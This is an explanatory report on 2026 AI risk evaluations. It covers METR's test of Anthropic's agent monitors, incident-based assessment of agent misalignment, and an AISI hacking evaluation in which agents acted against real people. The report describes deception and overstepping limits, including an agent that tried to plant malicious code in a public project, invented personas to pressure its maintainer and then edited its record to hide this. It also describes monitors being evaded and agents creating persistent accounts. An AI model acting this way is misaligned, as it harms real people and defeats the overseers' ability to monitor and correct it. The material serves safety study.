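A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's private notes and plans. The most capable models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This protection would weaken if future models could plan an attack without writing it down.

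In assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on incidents from real work and testing. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions, such as by using resources it wasn't meant to have, and by what it did to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

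A collection of incidents includes only those that somebody noticed and reported. A developer could also train away the behaviour that people catch without changing what the model would do when unobserved. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR therefore asks evaluators to examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR did a second round of risk assessment between August and October 2026, after the Hugging Face incident.

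### When AISI's own tests reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a test of hacking ability. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks, but AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

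In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people who urged the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of harm.

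The percentages are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

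AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task, but it could not be certain when they understood that their actions were affecting the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that attacks a real project because it thinks the project is part of a test has a different fault from one that knows the project is real, although the maintainer faces the same malicious code in both cases.

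The incident is good evidence that agents can obtain some resources outside a simulation. The agents created accounts and tried to recruit human help, and one offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same problem. The accounts still existed after the run ended, which gave later agents a small advantage that AISI had not intended. Agents could accumulate resources this way even if each ran for only a few hours.

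There is much less evidence that the agents could keep operating independently. AISI provided all the computing power, and the agents did not break out of its isolated machines or attack its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and no copy was running elsewhere to continue the work. The agents did not need to earn money or keep a server running. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident also depended on processors that other people paid for.

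Evaluators could learn more by giving an agent real money and accounts and seeing whether it could support itself for several months. AISI lists end-to-end tests in realistic environments as an important next step, but its incident shows why they are difficult to run safely. It now requires its evaluators to justify any internet access, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These controls protect the public but make the tests less realistic. A fully realistic test would also have to let the agent try to resist being shut down, and if it succeeded, the evaluators would have created a system that they couldn't shut down.
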